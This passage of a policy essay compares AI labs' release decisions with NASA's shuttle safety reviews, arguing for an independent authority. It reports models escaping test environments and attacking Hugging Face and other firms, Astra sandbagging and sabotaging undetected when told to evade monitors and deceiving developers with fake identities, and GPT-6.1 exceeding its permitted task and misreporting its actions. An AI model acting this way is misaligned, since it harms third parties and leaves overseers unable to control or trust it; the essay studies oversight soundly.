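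A second dispute concerned OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust," which the company announced on October 9, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

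Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who was right. Under the CAIB's fifth test, though, the company that wants to release the models should not also investigate and dismiss the people who check them. NASA has not entirely solved this problem either, because its technical authorities are independent of the projects but still work for the Administrator.

### Where the burden of proof lies

OpenAI puts the burden of proof on those who want to release a model that reaches the High threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is supposed to recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model scores below the preset marks in the automated tests, the SAG may recommend no further action, and anyone who is still worried has to make a case for deeper tests.

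OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch, as Google DeepMind's safety case also does. Thiokol's engineers needed a rule like that in 1986. A pause that depends on competitors puts the burden on those who want to stop, because they must first show that the competitors will stop too.

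California's SB 53 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice make some of these promises harder to break. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU code is voluntary. Companies that sign it commit to assessing and reducing their models' most serious risks and to reporting on each model, and they can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under both, the company mostly decides how much risk is acceptable, and neither requires a regulator's approval before a release.

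OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the promise to halt development at the Critical level and says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. The group worries that SB 53's penalties apply to the weaker document. The newer framework is stricter in at least one respect. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

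On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the bill would let the federal government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Boisjoly could not show that the O-rings would fail the next morning, and an official would find it even harder to show that an unreleased model is about to cause a catastrophe. Still, there are good reasons to make a government justify itself before it stops a company from selling a product. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

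### One waiver under two sets of rules

Suppose a company runs a full set of safety tests on a model and then trains it further. The product team wants to launch the new version next week based on the old test results.

OpenAI's rules require testing for every frontier model the company plans to release. An incremental update needs testing only if its capabilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly. This condition is somewhat circular, since testing is the main way to find out whether capabilities have increased. A model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

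If the SAG decides the new version is covered, the team must run the automated tests again. The framework has no procedure for waiving them, but the CEO can decide without the SAG and accept the risk, which has much the same effect as a waiver. The SSC could still halt the release if it found out in time. Skipping the tests might also violate the Frontier Governance Framework, which would expose OpenAI to a penalty in California after the launch.

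Under a CAIB-style authority, the team would have to apply for a waiver and show why the old results still hold, for example by listing every change in training and repeating the most sensitive tests. The authority could also run its own tests. If the evidence was unclear, it would refuse, and nobody responsible for the launch date could approve the waiver instead. Any waiver would cover only this release, and the authority would keep a record so that repeated waivers did not go unnoticed, as Mulloy's had. In most cases, the authority would probably tell the team to run the tests.

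### Arguments against an independent authority

The people who built a model usually know the most about it, so an outside authority might have to take their word, as NASA's safety staff did in 1986. The CAIB proposed giving the authority its own engineers, as Naval Reactors does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a step in that direction. Assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. This should help with expertise, but it does not give the assessors a veto, because under the Preparedness Framework outside opinions are only part of the evidence the SAG considers.

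Delay also does more harm in AI than it usually did at NASA. A late Shuttle flight mainly hurt the space program, but a late model may leave other people without something they need. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief window in which to find and fix security flaws with AI before attackers can make full use of it. An authority with no responsibility for schedule might give that too little weight. But it could approve a limited release, such as OpenAI's plan to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. Where delay would do real harm, a government could let a senior official overrule the authority publicly and give reasons, as Griffin did in 2006. That would fall short of what the CAIB wanted, but it would keep judgments about safety separate from judgments about timing.

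Competition is a harder objection. A company that submits to an authority while its rivals do not may lose business, and the public will be exposed to the rivals' models anyway. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly, remains more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop together.

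This is a good argument against expecting one company to bind itself alone, but a weaker one against a public authority that covers every developer in a country. OpenAI itself has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. Such an authority still would not cover foreign developers unless their governments agreed to something similar or it could control access to its own country's market.

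NASA's authority would also have had far more data, because shuttle engineers could examine O-ring and foam damage flight by flight. OpenAI's thresholds concern disasters that no AI has yet caused, so an authority there would be enforcing rules based largely on judgment and could easily be too strict or too lenient. But NASA's data did not prevent either accident, because the people running the program also decided what the data meant.

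AI companies are also starting to accumulate near misses. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. Under the CAIB's third test, someone independent would have decided whether those events were warning signs. To act on them, an AI authority would need power over internal testing as well as releases.

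## Releases from 2024 to 2026: rushed, undocumented, delayed and cancelled

### Less time to test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety testing into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testers finished. The report relied mainly on anonymous sources. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

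In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now had days to assess a new model, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and OpenAI's answer is plausible, since a computer can run many standard tests in parallel. But automation helps less when experts have to probe a model for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Setting the launch date before testing can also reverse the burden of proof, because testers then have to find a reason to stop before that date. A danger they would have found in the second month cannot delay the release. The Columbia engineers, who had no pictures of the wing, faced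 a similar problem.

### Missing reports and missing tests

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. If the card is missing, the company may still have done the tests, but outsiders can't check them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming." *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. In 2023 Google had promised the White House a report on every major release more powerful than existing models. Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published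 a card later in April. Also in 2025, OpenAI published the card for deep research, its online research tool, weeks after releasing the tool. Neither delay is evidence that the company skipped its tests.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and outside researchers found no system card for either. A Pro model appears to be the ordinary model run with more computing power, so it can attempt a problem several times and pick the best answer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covers the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2, and the card for GPT-5.4 covers only Thinking.

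If the underlying model is the same and its tests were thorough, the old results should mostly hold for a new version. OpenAI made this argument for the Pro version of GPT-5 in that model's card. It did not rerun most safety tests because it considered the standard version's results a good guide. But it repeated the biology tests, since the model was close to the High threshold and extra computing power could raise its scores.

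Deciding that a model needs no system card of its own works like a waiver. The GPT-5 decision was fairly good because OpenAI gave a reason and repeated the most sensitive tests. The decisions on GPT-4.1 and the later Pro models were worse because outsiders do not know who made those decisions or whether OpenAI repeated any tests. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argued in a similar case that if the company had skipped a full assessment to save time, it should say so.

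NASA kept its waivers on file, so investigators could count them and ask who had signed them. Investigators can't do this when a company decides that the requirement doesn't apply to a model, because the company then issues no waiver.

A developer can also document a model in an addendum to another model's system card instead of publishing a full one. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), deception and obeying warnings.

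### Who asked for the delays

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold up a release is the sworn testimony that its chair, Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the committee had "sort of formally requested" two delays and had often asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

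Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power. Because Kolter testified in May, neither request can have been about the models that OpenAI delayed and cancelled later that year. It is also unclear from his account what would happen if the CEO refused. The power to ask for more data is still useful because it makes the people who want to launch supply the evidence, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to supply evidence against launching.

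In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for hacking, from general release on its own initiative. It released a safer version in June, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called that release "deliberately more conservative," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Only two months before it withheld the model, Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause. A company can therefore be cautious without a rule that requires it, but outsiders then have less reason to expect the same caution next time.

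In June the US government asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect a staggered release, with a short list of trusted partners getting the model first and the government "approving access customer by customer." The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

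This account rests on reports of what Altman told his employees. If it is accurate, for a few weeks customers had to wait for government approval, and the government did not have to prove a danger. No law required OpenAI to accept this. The arrangement partly resembled the authority the CAIB proposed, but it had no published standard that a company could meet or dispute. By August the administration was working on a regular process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies that had heard the plan still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

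### Astra: four weeks from doubt to release

OpenAI's own announcements document the next delay, which makes it easier to follow.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 6 | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| August 7 | Announced this and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
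| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the clearest example of an AI company putting the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe, as the CAIB wanted. The company acted before it had shown that Astra could attack well-defended systems on its own.

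OpenAI was also willing to pause when its main rival, Anthropic, was not. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough to carry on, a few days before OpenAI described its pauses in more detail.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI tested Astra, which got a perfect score on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through the defenses of both.

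The release depended instead on whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems rather than do the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none.

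These are large improvements, though OpenAI still had no written standard for Critical safeguards to judge them by. In its three announcements about Astra, OpenAI did not identify the person or committee that approved the release. Four weeks is more than GPT-4o reportedly got, but OpenAI had to both strengthen and test the safeguards in that time.

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that some results had got worse. Astra's written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehavior, was less informative than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that testers had instructed Astra to do this and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall.

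OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on alignment from two outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a less reassuring result that the UK institute published on September 28, more than three weeks after the release. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, said it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

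The institute and OpenAI ran different tests, so both results may be right. An independent authority would have had to decide before the launch which result mattered more.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had scrapped it, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave the reasons on the record.

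GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). One measured whether the model stayed within the task it had permission to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. It also took actions in other companies' software without asking the user first, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

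OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developer conference, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson considered whether OpenAI had staged the cancellation for publicity, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company can stop a release under schedule pressure. It also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, since nobody had to show that GPT-6.1 would cause a disaster.

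Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but not of how OpenAI reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight, saying such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was left to the company.

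OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool and its developer service, all on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes its main findings. On most alignment tests the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. It was the first model OpenAI released that reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

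GPT-6.1 failed partly because it reported its actions inaccurately, and GPT-6.2 was approved although it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure. The difference may have been small, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to tolerate it. But without GPT-6.1's scores and a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI relaxed it.

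The results on monitoring look more like what Vaughan found at NASA. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was harder still in some tests. OpenAI accepted both declines. If each model only has to be about as good as the last one, small losses can add up without any single release looking unreasonable. Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores may hide a decline, because models are getting better at recognizing tests. To its credit, OpenAI published these losses prominently.

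### How a release differs from a launch

A Shuttle launch could not be undone after the boosters lit, but a company usually releases a model in stages and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model later. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to business customers in its Daybreak program and planned to add ChatGPT subscribers and software developers over the next few days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

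A limited release can provide evidence about a wider one, so AI developers give up less by being cautious than NASA did. This also weakens the case for demanding complete proof before anyone outside the developer may use a model. Both points hold only if somebody watches the early users closely and can withdraw access when things go wrong.

A company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can copy and run them. In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of such a model for more safety tests, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Sam Altman said that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model that August. Publishing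 weights is the AI release decision most like a rocket launch, so the case for an independent check beforehand is strongest there.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows a more serious limit of the comparison, because it happened during an internal test at OpenAI. The government's concern in June had been which customers should get GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitors for the models' reasoning were not running. The company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

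Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. Its Claude models broke into three companies during its own tests, which also lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have been using the model.

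NASA has had accidents before launch too. The 1967 Apollo fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal on the pad. But a flight readiness review comes before the most dangerous part of a mission. For an AI model, some of the most dangerous work may come before the release decision, when the company tests what the model can do with its safeguards switched off.

In response, OpenAI now does part of its review earlier, and Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. But the problems that led to the Hugging Face attack began about two months earlier, when models still in training found a way onto the internet, so a check before internal use would have come too late.
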